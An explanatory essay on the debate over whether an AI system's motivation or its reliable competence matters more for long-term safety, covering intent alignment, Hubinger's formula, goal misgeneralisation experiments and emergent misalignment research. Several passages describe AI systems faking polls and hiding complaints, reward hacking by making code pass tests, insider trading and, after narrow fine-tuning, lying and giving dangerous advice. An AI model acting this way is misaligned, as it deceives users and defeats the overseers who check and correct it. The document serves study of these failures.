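# Whether good goals or reliable capabilities matter more for long-term AI safety

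## What the question asks

AI alignment research studies how to get AI systems to act as people want. A system can fail at this because it pursues a goal nobody wanted, or because it pursues the right goal badly. Researchers have argued since at least 2018 about which of these failures matters more once AI systems become far more powerful than today's. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and Rohin Shah, now at Google DeepMind, hold that the urgent task is to build systems that try to do the right thing. Wei Dai and Vanessa Kosoy replied that a system with excellent intentions could still do irreparable damage through poor judgement.

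### The well-meaning assistant

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI system (A) aligned with its operator (H), the person or organisation whose wishes it is there to serve, when “A is trying to do what H wants it to do.” He compares such a system to a human assistant who tries as hard as he can to do what his employer wants. The assistant may still misunderstand an instruction, know too little about the world to foresee a side effect, or foresee it without realising that his employer would mind. Christiano would call both the assistant and the AI system aligned despite such mistakes.

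The key word is "trying", which makes alignment a fact about the assistant's motives. If he learned more about his employer, he would become a better assistant, but on this definition he would be no more aligned. The definition doesn't guarantee safety either. Christiano allows that an aligned system could make a mistake as serious as building an unaligned AI system while trying to build another aligned one.

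The phrase "what H wants" is ambiguous, and Christiano clarifies it with a distinction from philosophy. Suppose the assistant goes to the shop to buy apples because he believes his employer likes them, when in fact she prefers oranges. On a *de re* reading ("about the thing"), he is not trying to do what she wants, because she wants oranges and he is not trying to get them. On a *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), he is, because he is trying to get whatever she wants and apples are his guess at what that is. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading. The difference shows when somebody corrects the assistant. If he was trying to please his employer, he now has a reason to go back for oranges, but if he simply wanted apples, he has none. Much of the hope that researchers place in good motivation rests on this readiness to accept correction, which they call corrigibility.

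An aligned assistant would also try to find out what his employer wants. Whether he should call her from the shop depends on how much the fruit matters to her, how sure he is of his guess and how much the call would annoy her. He can misjudge this too, and not call when he should.

Christiano acknowledges that the definition is extremely imprecise. It is not clear what it means for a machine-learning system to "try". He thinks it is a mistake to equate a system's motive with the objective its developers trained it for, and gives humans as a counterexample, since evolution selected people for reproductive fitness but few people try to maximise it. He considers "what H wants" even more problematic, and counts clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. The concept may not apply to the least capable systems, just as it may make no sense to ask whether an assistant is aligned with an employer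 he cannot recognise.

### Motivation, competence and reliability

A system's motivation is what it is trying to achieve, whether or not it succeeds. Its competence is the knowledge, judgement and skill it uses in trying. Shah adopted this distinction to divide the whole safety problem into two parts.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by what the AI system knows. Misalignment is when the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and a mistake is when it did not know that its outputs would cause such harm. For example, an AI agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a transmission line and burns it out, unaware that the line needed maintenance. The paper uses "knowing" very broadly, so misalignment includes a system that training has led to believe sincerely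 that some harmful action is good and that its developer is wrong to object.

Goal specification is another separate task, which involves stating a goal, or training it into a system, so that it matches what people want. A shop owner who pays a salesman for each contract signed may find that half the customers cancel within a week. The salesman did what the bonus scheme rewarded, and whoever wrote the scheme is at fault. *AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes the name "aimability" for making a system do what its makers or users intend, whether good or bad, and "goalcraft" for choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes.

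Capability reliability is how consistently, predictably and robustly a system performs a task, and how severe its failures are. A system may be capable of a task without being reliable at it. Most drivers can park in a tight space, but fewer can do it every time, in the rain, without touching the car behind. The definition includes severity because a driver who often stops too far from the kerb is safer than one who very occasionally mounts the pavement.

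Researchers had made similar distinctions before 2018. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) listed three challenges in building a smarter-than-human system: creating an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, formally specifying beneficial goals, and ensuring that the agent cooperates while its programmers improve its design. They included the third because they considered mistakes in early systems inevitable.

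Motivation and reliability can vary independently, which gives four combinations. The bookkeeper of a small shop can illustrate all of them.

- **Good motivation, reliable capability.** She is honest and careful. The accounts balance every month and the owner rarely thinks about them.
- **Good motivation, unreliable capability.** He is honest but erratic. He pays one supplier twice and forgets another, is mortified when the owner notices, and helps to put it right.
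- **Bad motivation, reliable capability.** She steals, and is good at her job. The accounts balance every month because she makes them balance, while money leaves through small invoices from a company she secretly owns.
- **Bad motivation, unreliable capability.** He tries to steal and is bad at it. He transfers the takings to an account in his own name, and the bank rings the owner within days.

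A careful employee and a skilled thief can produce the same monthly accounts, so an owner who looks only at results cannot tell them apart. Reliability is also not good in itself, because an accounting course would make an honest bookkeeper more useful but a clumsy thief more dangerous. This is the intuition behind putting motivation first.

People disagree about the honest but erratic bookkeeper. He seems the lesser worry when the owner can repair his errors, because he does not hide them. But some errors can't be repaired. If he forgets to renew the fire insurance and the shop burns down the following week, the owner can't undo the loss, even if the bookkeeper admits his mistake.

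### Harm that nobody can put right

Long-term safety, in this dispute, means avoiding harm so large or so lasting that humanity cannot correct it afterwards. Researchers draw the boundary in slightly different places. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan described an existential risk as the risk of something that would incapacitate humanity and limit its possibilities about as drastically as extinction would. Christiano broadly accepted this but said he had no bright line in mind and thinks instead about what fraction of humanity's potential people should expect to lose. Shah and colleagues focus on the size of the harm, and define severe harm as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". A terrible accident from which the world recovered in a generation might well meet their definition but not Filan's.

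Most errors that trouble users of AI products are far less serious than the disasters that long-term AI safety is concerned with. For a customer-service chatbot, or a program that drafts contracts for a lawyer to check, it is natural to rank reliability above motivation. Wrong answers reach customers every day and cost the company money. A product with some odd aim of its own would have little means of pursuing it, and the company could withdraw the product the same day.

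These conditions may not last as systems become more capable and people hand more work to them. Filan asked Christiano why a badly motivated AI system should be so much worse than a bad employee. Christiano thought the comparison was fair if the numbers were right. He imagined a world where machines do virtually all the important cognitive work, which would be like having ten bad employees for every human, some of them running the armed forces. Taking the work back would then be hard, because people might have no other way of doing it nearly as efficiently, and because by the time they realised things were going badly, the systems might have seized the means people would need to reassign it.

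Human checking may also weaken. The lawyer who reads the draft contract makes its errors tolerable only as long as she can spot them. Shah and colleagues see nothing in the current approach to building AI that would stop systems at the human level, and they expect supervision to get harder as systems become more capable than their supervisors.

This argument supports only the conclusion that counting what goes wrong in present products cannot by itself settle the ranking for systems with much more power over the world. It does not show that motivation must rank first. A system that runs a power grid or an army also has more opportunities to make mistakes, and a supervisor who cannot follow its reasoning will miss them as easily as bad intentions. Greater competence might remove most of these mistakes, or only the small ones, leaving the rare, very harmful ones.

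### From "control" to "intent alignment"

The vocabulary of the debate has changed several times. In *Superintelligence* (2014) the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of the "control problem", which Christiano describes as coping with the possibility that an AI system has different preferences from its operator. "Alignment" came into use at the end of that year. The researcher known as davidad, in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, traces it to the phrase "the value alignment problem" in a November 2014 essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A contributor to *When was the term AI alignment coined* recalls that Russell suggested the word to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that had until then spoken of "Friendly AI"; another contributor asked Russell, who said that he had not coined the name. MIRI left out "value" so that people would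 not mistake teaching a machine what to value for the whole problem. Christiano kept writing "control" until some people objected, then adopted "alignment" in the narrower sense of avoiding the difference in preferences altogether, which excludes measures such as locking a hostile system in a secure box. By the time of his interview with Filan he was specifying "intent alignment". Others have kept the wide sense because they want a name for the whole job of getting good results. Yudkowsky, in *AI alignment*, applies the term to the entire topic of developing advanced systems that produce good outcomes when people run them, and compares it to pointing a rocket in the right direction. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, in *Don't call it AI alignment*, thinks it a good term for the technical side of getting good outcomes from AI, though he admits that this conflicts with how Russell and Christiano use it.

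Whether the question makes sense depends on how alignment is defined. Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Under this definition, reliability is part of alignment, so the erratic bookkeeper is not aligned, and it would be odd to ask whether alignment or reliability matters more. The question does make sense for intent alignment, because a system can be fully intent-aligned and still be unreliable.

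### Harm, likelihood and research priority

Someone who asks whether motivation matters more than reliability may want to know which failure would do more harm, which is more likely, or which needs more research now. People often confuse these questions, although their answers can differ. For example, a house fire does more harm than a burst pipe, but a burst pipe is more likely. To decide whether to work on the smoke alarm or the plumbing first, a householder also needs to know what condition each is in and whether someone else is already going to fix it.

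Christiano's own figures are easy to misread because one of them combines harm with likelihood. He told Filan that a failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That number already allows for the chance that the failure never happens, so it is not an estimate of how bad the failure would be. He put the loss close to 100% if people failed at alignment as badly as possible.

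The expected loss from a failure is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do, but the value of research depends on how much it would reduce that loss. In an invented example, bad motivation has a 10% chance of destroying all of the future's value, an expected loss of 10%. Honest error has a 30% chance of destroying a tenth of it, an expected loss of 3%, so bad motivation is the greater danger. Now suppose a year's work on motivation would lower the probability of bad motivation from 10% to 9.9%, while the same effort spent on error would lower the probability of honest error from 30% to 15%. The work on motivation would then save 0.1% of the future's value, and the work on error would save 1.5%, fifteen times as much.

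Who else is working on a problem also matters. Soares and Fallenstein restricted their agenda to problems that were, among other things, tractable and uncrowded. They described program verification, which means proving mathematically that software behaves as specified, as absolutely crucial to extremely reliable programs. But they left it out, mainly because an active research community was already studying it.

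Shah and colleagues leave AI mistakes out of the scope of their paper because they expect severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misalignment or deliberate misuse. They also say that ordinary safety practice can reduce the risk from mistakes further. A critic could accept their estimate and still object to giving mistakes lower priority, for instance because they doubt that ordinary practice will be enough.

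In his 2018 post, Christiano preferred the narrow meaning of "alignment" partly because a broader one would include many problems he thought much less urgent. Dai objected that anyone who used the word in the narrow sense would seem to accept Christiano's ranking of those problems too. Christiano conceded that he should not have written the sentence about urgency, because a definition is a bad way to implicitly decide which research comes first.

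## Separating motivation from competence

Ranking motivation against reliability requires a way to tell which of the two failed in a given case. Shah proposed one in 2018, in reply to Christiano's definition of alignment. He suggested splitting the work of building a safe AI system into getting it to try to do what people want, and then making it competent enough to succeed.

### Two ways to divide the problem

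Shah contrasted this with an older division, which he called definition–optimisation, in which researchers first define the behaviour they want and then work out how to obtain it. For a household robot, they might write a rule that scores every possible state of the house, and then build a machine that maximises the score. Defining the behaviour is hard enough to have its own line of research, ambitious value learning, which aims to learn human values well enough to supply the definition.

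Under the motivation–competence split, the robot can start work without a finished scoring rule. It begins with a rough idea of what the household likes, and learning more is part of its job.

Shah preferred this division mainly because he thought it put the urgent difficulty into one half. That is a claim about risk and needs its own argument. His other reasons concern how the division works. One is that humans already manage the motivation half. He could easily imagine a person sincerely trying to help him, but not one who could work out the best possible behaviour for his goals or carry it out. The human example is encouraging because it shows that a mind can be well motivated, but it doesn't show how to produce good motivation in a machine.

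The division also leaves room for interaction. A helper can ask questions, report back and change its plans, whereas a definition that has to be complete in advance has no natural place for this exchange. Shah later compared intent alignment to an assistance game, a mathematical model of a human and an AI system working together. In the model, the system starts out unsure of the human's goals, assigns a probability to each possibility, and gathers information so that it can help more. A system that was trying to help would have the same reason to learn. Shah hoped it would do so without the model's assumptions, such as the assumption that the human has a fixed set of goals.

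Shah also expected small errors in a system's motivation to do less damage than small errors in a score it maximises. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide once someone tries hard to maximise it. A robot scored only on clear floors might throw away the children's toys, but a helper with a slightly wrong idea of tidiness would probably stop when the children protested. Shah admitted that much depends on what "slightly wrong" means for a motivation.

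Shah's last reason was the track record of research that modelled AI systems as expected utility maximisers, agents that give every outcome a number and choose the action with the highest average. Researchers had long taken this approach, and it had produced many negative results and few positive ones. This is weak evidence for the alternative because, as Shah conceded, hardly anyone had worked on it and nobody could know whether it would do better.

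Shah conceded two other drawbacks. The first is that motivation–competence is imprecise and informal, while expected utility has a well-developed mathematical theory. The second is that many researchers would say any sufficiently intelligent system will behave like an expected utility maximiser, so the problems of definition–optimisation will arise however the work is divided. Shah did not find that argument compelling.

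### Halves that may not come apart

Dai pointed out another drawback, which is that good motivation may not transfer to a stronger optimiser as easily as a correct scoring rule does. If researchers solved motivation by building a perfect imitation of a person who wants to help, the imitation would be only as able as that person, and there is no obvious way to combine it with a general method for making systems more competent. Shah agreed, saying that nobody could formally specify what kind of thing a motivation is, so people working on competence would need to know how the motivation problem had been solved. He hoped to solve motivation first and leave competence for later.

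Dai then imagined giving the imitation a superintelligent oracle, a system that answers questions. The imitation carelessly asks a question that leads the oracle to destroy the world. Shah first called this a failure of competence, because the imitation neither wanted nor foresaw that outcome. Dai replied that once the oracle started its destructive work, the system as a whole was no longer trying to do what its operator wanted. Shah accepted that if one insists on talking about the combined system's motivation, then it fails on motivation, mostly because it has no single one.

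Christiano answered that the combination is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such questions. As Dai observed, this makes alignment a property of a system together with its situation, so it is unclear when anyone could call a system aligned. The example also shows how a failure of competence can cause a failure of motivation. A well-meaning system that becomes more capable by delegating to other systems can, through poor judgement, bring in a badly motivated one.

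Christiano argued that the AI systems people will probably build by default don't fit the older definition–optimisation division either, so insisting on it rules out most of the designs that matter.

### Hubinger's formula

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, tried to make the relation between the two halves exact. His formula was:

*intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment*

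Impact alignment, the result people care about, means that a system doesn't take actions we would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic. Intent alignment and capability robustness are both defined in terms of the system's "behavioural objective", the goal it appears to be pursuing, judging by what it does. A system is intent-aligned, in Hubinger's sense, if pursuing that goal perfectly would lead to no such actions. It has capability robustness if it performs well on that goal even in situations unlike its training.

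Intent alignment alone allows a system to pursue a harmless goal incompetently, and capability robustness alone allows it to pursue a harmful goal skillfully. Having both is sufficient for a system to be harmless but not necessary, because a system can also be harmless through weakness or luck.

Intent alignment concerns perfect pursuit of the goal, while capability robustness requires only that the system perform *well*. A system that does well 9,999 times and causes a disaster the next time may have a high average score, so the formula's conclusion follows only if "well" excludes rare disasters. Perfect pursuit is also a demanding test. Selling as many pies as possible is a harmless goal for a baker, but it might be harmful for a system with unlimited power to pursue it. If so, a system with that goal would fail Hubinger's test even if it never acquired that power.

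Hubinger's definition of intent alignment also differs from Christiano's, since it starts from what the system does rather than what it is trying to do. A contributor to the online discussion *intent alignment seems incoherent* says that the term usually means doing what some person or limited group wants, often implicitly in the short term, and that Hubinger's definition has not been used much.

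### What counts as knowing

In later work at Google DeepMind, Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from a mistake by whether the system knew of the harm, without using the word "trying". The distinction therefore depends on what "know" covers.

One way to separate motivation from competence is to look at the reason for the harmful output. An intrinsic reason is one that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present somewhere in the system or its training process. An extrinsic reason lies in surroundings that the system had no information about. For example, an AI system might joke about death to a user who is at a funeral. If nobody has told the system about the funeral, the reason is extrinsic and the joke is a mistake. If the user had mentioned the funeral, the reason would have been available to the system, and the same joke could count as misalignment.

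The system does not need to be able to state the reason, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the system's internal activity, to detect it. Shah and colleagues compare this to a person's unconscious biases. They count a loan-approval system as misaligned if it rejects minority applicants more often because some part of it responds to their group. This does not require assuming that the system wants to harm them.

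They chose this broad sense of knowledge with a remedy in mind, which they call informed oversight. If an overseer knew everything the system knew when it produced an output, and always judged correctly whether to endorse that output, this would rule out misalignment but not mistakes. For example, a system might design a new chemical compound that turns out to be destructive. The overseer could examine the system thoroughly without finding the danger, because it comes from a property of the compound that the system doesn't know about either.

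Sorting failures by their remedy makes sense in engineering, but it changes what the dispute is about. Christiano would treat an honest assistant's blind spot as a lack of knowledge or judgement. Shah and colleagues would treat it as misalignment if it came from the assistant's training. Two researchers could therefore agree on the causes of a set of failures and still disagree about how many were failures of alignment.

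The boundary may also move as systems improve. One of the paper's examples of a mistake is an AI system that failed to recognise a sarcastic suggestion to add glue to pizza so the cheese would stick, and passed it on as serious advice. If a later system represented internally that the suggestion was a joke and still passed it on, the reason would be intrinsic, and the same advice would count as misalignment.

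### Three hard cases

Suppose a system learns what a man wants by watching him. Its designers assumed that people always choose what they want most. The man is trying to give up crisps but eats them every evening, so the system keeps the cupboard full of them.

The system may well be aligned on Christiano's definition, since it is trying to get the man what he wants but is wrong about what that is. It probably isn't aligned on Hubinger's definition, because it seems to be pursuing a steady supply of crisps, and pursuing that goal perfectly would be bad for the man. Shah and colleagues would probably call it misaligned too, because the false assumption is built into it.

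Telling the system about the error may help show whether it was trying to serve the man. If it stops buying crisps when he explains, that becomes more credible. But a system whose model of people doesn't include temptation might ignore the explanation because he still eats the crisps. It would then keep buying them indefinitely, and a person could reasonably doubt that this still counted as helping him.

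Training can also lead a system to believe that a harmful act is good. Shah and colleagues describe a stock-trading system that training rewards for making money and punishes for insider trading only when it is caught. The system may come to believe sincerely that its trades are legitimate, perhaps by forgetting the fraudulent step. They class this as misalignment because training rewarded the system for getting away with fraud. If sincerity were the test, training could make a misaligned system aligned merely by changing its beliefs about its own conduct.

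Another of their scenarios is harder for Christiano's definition. An AI system helping to plan a city decides that every neighbourhood should have the same layout. It knows that most people would dislike this but believes they would agree if they knew better, so it invents favourable polls and hides complaints. Christiano told Dai that he uses "wants" in an idealised sense that is hard to define, not just for what the operator would say today. The planning system could claim to serve those idealised wishes, but its conduct counts against the claim, since people can't come to know better if the system hides the evidence from them. Still, without a clearer account of "wants", the definition alone isn't enough to distinguish sincere service from paternalism.

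Christiano and Shah agree that it makes little sense to ask whether a program that recognises handwritten digits is trying to help anyone. In his exchange with Dai, Shah thought that probably all deep learning systems were still too weak for talk of motivation to make sense. By 2025 he and his colleagues were planning for deep learning systems that might pursue a long-term goal and hide it from their developers. Their criterion also works for simpler systems. A simple loan classifier has no motives to examine, but researchers can still ask whether the reason for its bad decisions lies inside it.

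### Kosoy's objection

Kosoy drew a more radical conclusion from cases like the first. She asked where the line falls between being wrong about what the user wants and optimising something completely unrelated to it. No feature of the algorithm seems to mark that line. If the man preferred salted crisps and the system bought vinegar ones, most people would call it a mistake. But if the system's picture of him became worse in small steps, its purchases would eventually have nothing to do with his preferences, even though the program might still contain a variable named "what the user wants".

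She concluded that intent alignment depends on how people interpret an algorithm's behaviour as well as on the algorithm itself. This is a serious fault in a safety property, because whether a system harms people does not depend on anyone's interpretation. She added that, to the extent that the notion is well defined, it is too weak to address the urgent core of the problem, and she constructed a case in which a well-meaning system does catastrophic harm. She preferred definition–optimisation, which researchers can at least state mathematically.

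Shah had already granted that the notion was imprecise, and attributed much of this disagreement to different views about how useful theory is. Doctors used the idea of infection before anyone had seen a bacterium, and a rough distinction may guide research in the same way. But the comparison works only if the distinction refers to something real, and a mathematical result gives some reason to doubt that behaviour alone can reveal it.

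### One behaviour, three explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that an agent's behaviour alone does not uniquely determine its goals and its way of pursuing them. They describe an agent by a reward function *R*, which assigns a value to each outcome, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. They represent the behaviour as a policy *π*, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. Any pair of *p* and *R* for which *p*(*R*) = *π* is a possible explanation of the behaviour. Roughly, *R* is the agent's motivation and *p* is its competence.

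Suppose someone looks over a wall and sees that the neighbour's garden gets water whenever the soil is dry and none when it is damp. She can't see who or what is watering it, and at least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Value of watering dry soil and leaving damp soil alone | Value of doing the opposite | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational agent | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest value |
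| Anti-rational agent | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest value |
| Fixed rule | 0 | 0 | Ignores values and waters when the soil is dry |

Three systems can water plants in exactly the same way for different reasons. A rational agent wants healthy plants and acts accordingly. An anti-rational agent wants the plants to suffer but always does what it wants least. A fixed rule waters them without wanting anything. Someone trying to help each system get what it wants would look after the plants in the first case, ruin them in the second, and have nothing to do in the third.

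Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to fit new behaviour. If the water stays off during a frost, the observer can add a 1 for that to the first explanation, a −1 to the second and a clause to the rule in the third. Asking the agent doesn't help either, if its answers are just more behaviour. An anti-rational agent that hates healthy plants would also say that it loves them, if that were the answer it valued least.

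The natural response is that the second explanation is far too complicated and that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, should rule it out. The paper's title refers to this response. A standard measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. *K*(*π*) is the length of the shortest program for the behaviour, and *K*(*p*, *R*) is the length of the shortest program for an explanation. The argument has two steps.

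1. Anyone who has a program for an explanation can get a program for the behaviour by adding a short instruction to apply *p* to *R*. So *K*(*π*) is at most *K*(*p*, *R*) + *a*, where *a* is the length of that instruction.
2. Anyone who has a program for the behaviour can build each of the three explanations above with another short instruction, such as "value whatever this program does at 1, everything else at 0, and choose the highest". So each of the three has length at most *K*(*π*) + *b*.

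Together these imply that no explanation, including the true one, can be shorter than any of the three by more than *a* + *b*. That amount is fixed however complicated the behaviour is, and it is negligible for behaviour as complicated as a human's. The true explanation of a human may even be longer, since it has to describe the person's real preferences as well as their forgetfulness, habits and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as an error, and that they cannot get these assumptions from behaviour.

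This is a problem for Hubinger's formula because he defines both of its terms by the goal that a system's behaviour reveals. Assuming that the system plans perfectly would settle the planner but not the goal, because many different reward functions can make the same behaviour the best choice. It would also make the second term uninformative, since every system performs perfectly by the standard of a goal inferred this way. The problem also arises in robotics. Many robots plan a path by making small improvements to a first guess, and can get stuck with a poor path. An engineer who assumed that such a path had been planned perfectly would infer a different goal from the one the robot's designers had given it.

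### Evidence from outside the behaviour

The theorem shows that behaviour without assumptions is not enough to separate motivation from competence, but people hardly ever lack assumptions. The woman at the wall knows that gardeners usually like plants, that sprinklers exist and that nobody has ever met an anti-rational agent. She can also climb over and look. If she finds a moisture sensor and a valve, the third explanation fits best. People judge each other in the same way, and can often tell a colleague who can't do a job from one who doesn't want to.

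Researchers have similar resources with AI systems. They know what they rewarded in training, and they can use probes to look for information inside the system and run experiments. Suppose a system keeps writing faulty code. If it writes correct code when the prompt clearly asks for it, or after training on a handful of examples, it probably already had the ability and was not using it. If thousands of examples make little difference, it probably lacks the ability.

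Such experiments do not refute Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. The policy in their proof already includes what the agent would do in every situation, so a new prompt only reveals more of it. The coding experiment is informative because researchers also assume that a handful of examples cannot teach a system to program. That assumption is very plausible, and so is the assumption that no system is systematically anti-rational. Together, they let researchers attribute many failures to motivation or competence with fair confidence, which is enough to make it meaningful to ask which matters more. But the first assumption is based on the systems researchers have already studied. If a much more capable system could learn a difficult skill from a handful of examples, the same experiment would no longer show whether it had lacked the skill or withheld it.

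## How goals fail while abilities hold

Developers give a modern AI system its goals indirectly, by letting it act, scoring the results, and adjusting its internal settings so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This process can produce a highly skilled system that pursues something its developers never wanted. That happens either because the scores were wrong or because the system learned the wrong goal from accurate scores.

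### Wrong scores and wrong lessons

If human raters tend to prefer agreeable answers to candid ones, training a chatbot on their ratings will produce one that flatters users. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this kind of failure, in which the ratings do not capture what the developers wanted, goal misspecification. It contrasts this with goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that looks correct during training but turns out to be wrong afterwards.

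Goal misgeneralisation can happen even if a model scores perfectly in training. For example, a manager might praise a new waiter whenever he brings customers what they ordered. If every customer in his first month orders soup, the praise fits "bring people what they order" and "bring people soup" equally well. Nobody can tell which he has learned until a customer orders something else.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the score helps to tell these failures apart. The flatterer keeps earning high scores while doing what its developers don't want. The waiter who brings soup to the man who ordered fish would get no praise, so a manager who was still watching would notice. The flatterer needs better scoring, whereas the waiter needs a more varied first month. A system can have both problems if its scores are slightly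 wrong and it then draws a wrong lesson from them.

Langosco and colleagues list two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that work in new situations, since otherwise the system just memorises its moves and fails when the situation changes. There must also be a proxy, a substitute goal that matches the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. They consider both conditions easy to meet, because almost every real task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. Even when both conditions hold, a system may learn the intended goal. It is more likely to learn the proxy if the proxy is simpler or brings reward more often.

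### Robustness with two axes

Vladimir Mikulik's *2-D Robustness* (2019) proposes describing robustness, the degree to which a system keeps working in situations unlike its training, along two axes, capability and alignment. In an unfamiliar situation, a system may lose its skill and break, or it may keep its skill and use it for something other than the intended goal. People often speak of robustness as a single quantity, which doesn't distinguish between these failures. The two axes correspond roughly to the two terms of Hubinger's formula.

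*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that showed both a failure of ability and a failure of goals. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated world, in an order that changed each time. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. Because it followed so well, its reward ended far below zero, whereas an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have ended with 0 or 1.

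Suppose engineers now fixed the agent's trouble with the upside-down view. It could then follow both good and bad guides in more situations. Greater capability robustness is therefore an improvement only if alignment is equally robust. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates this with a system that plans by predicting the results of its actions and then judging those results. Better predictions normally make such a system more useful, but if its judgement is consistently biased, they make it more effective at reaching the wrong results.

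Mikulik concluded that if a system is capable enough to hinder attempts to shut it down, people might prefer it to become totally confused in new situations rather than competently pursue the wrong objective. The preference depends on what the system is doing when it becomes confused. Standing still is harmless for an agent in a game but dangerous for a lorry on a motorway. Mikulik claimed only that the competent failure "seems in general more dangerous".

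He also admitted that he had no obvious way to measure the two axes. One reader suggested inferring a system's goal from its behaviour, training a new system on that goal, and counting how many steps the new system needs to catch up. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that inferring goals from behaviour always requires assumptions, so this method would need them too.

Langosco and colleagues made such assumptions openly and tested the result on a small grid of squares. They compared two explanations of a path *τ* that a system had taken. It might be an "agent" pursuing some goal *R*, or a "device" following some fixed policy *d* without any goal:

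*p*<sub>agent</sub>(*τ*) = Σ<sub>*R*</sub> *p*(*τ* | *R*) *η*(*R*)

*p*<sub>device</sub>(*τ*) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *p*(*τ* | *d*) *η*(*d*)

The weights *η* represent how plausible each goal or policy is before anyone sees the path. If the system earns little reward in the new situation and the agent explanation fits better on average, Langosco and colleagues call the failure goal misgeneralisation. One system kept heading for the place where its target used to be, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. The probability was only 0.0674 for another system, which had memorised a route and got lost when it started from a different square. The method works where researchers can list every possible goal, but its creators concede that useful weights are hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments.

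### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation used a video game called CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. Agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated the levels, so the agents could not succeed by memorising a few, but during training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to random places that the agent could reach.

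The agents crossed the new levels competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. They seemed to have learned "move right" rather than "get the coin". Both goals had led to the same behavior in training, and moving right was apparently easier to learn.

Counting collected coins is a poor way to detect this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right and then moved the coin. A baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time. The trained agent exceeded that by only 3.63%, and it may have done so by avoiding lava and monsters and not getting stuck. Someone who saw only that it collected the coin in more than half the levels could easily have believed that it was trying to get the coin.

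Langosco and colleagues also checked whether the agent had learned to go right or to go to the wall, since either would explain its behaviour. When they made the wall at the end permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates how much reward is coming, gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The part of the agent that chose its moves had thus learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall.

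This is good evidence that an agent can stay skilled while pursuing the wrong goal, but not that the network contained anything like a wish to go right. The "goal" of going right is a description that predicts what the agent does in new levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues use the word "goal" in the same sense, and say their definition does not require a desire or an internal representation of a goal.

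The researchers also created the ambiguity themselves. In a companion experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem (89% of 102 cases, excluding those where the red line blocked the way). This was a mistake only if its trainers wanted it to find lines rather than yellow things, and the training was consistent with either goal.

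Generalisation in CoinRun improved greatly when the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. But they knew that the coin's position mattered. A developer who doesn't know which coincidence a system has learned to rely on cannot remove it so easily.

The same failure can occur without reinforcement learning. Shah, Varma and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of sums with two unknown quantities, in which the computer asked for each quantity before answering. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" The examples apparently taught it to ask at least one question first.

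### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The proxies in these experiments were close to the intended goal. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that models could stray much further from what was intended. They fine-tuned well-behaved language models, training them further on a smaller set of examples in which a user asked for help with Python code and the assistant supplied insecure code without a warning. Afterwards the models misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

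The researchers also fine-tuned models on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it for a security course. Most of the broad misbehaviour then disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) observes that the two sets of examples had nearly identical text and differed only in the implied intent. The original models seem to have learned something about what kind of assistant would secretly hand over dangerous code, as well as how to write it.

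Emergent misalignment is not a clear case of either failure. The training signal was bad because it rewarded insecure code. But it did not reward praise of Nazis, which the models went on to produce, so the signal alone does not explain their behavior.

Betley's group chose the bad examples on purpose. Developers can also reward bad behaviour by accident, when a system exploits a flaw in the scoring, for instance by making a program pass its tests without doing its job. This specification failure is called reward hacking. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic linked reward hacking on coding tasks to broader misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model still misbehaved in some contexts after the Anthropic team trained it further on human feedback.

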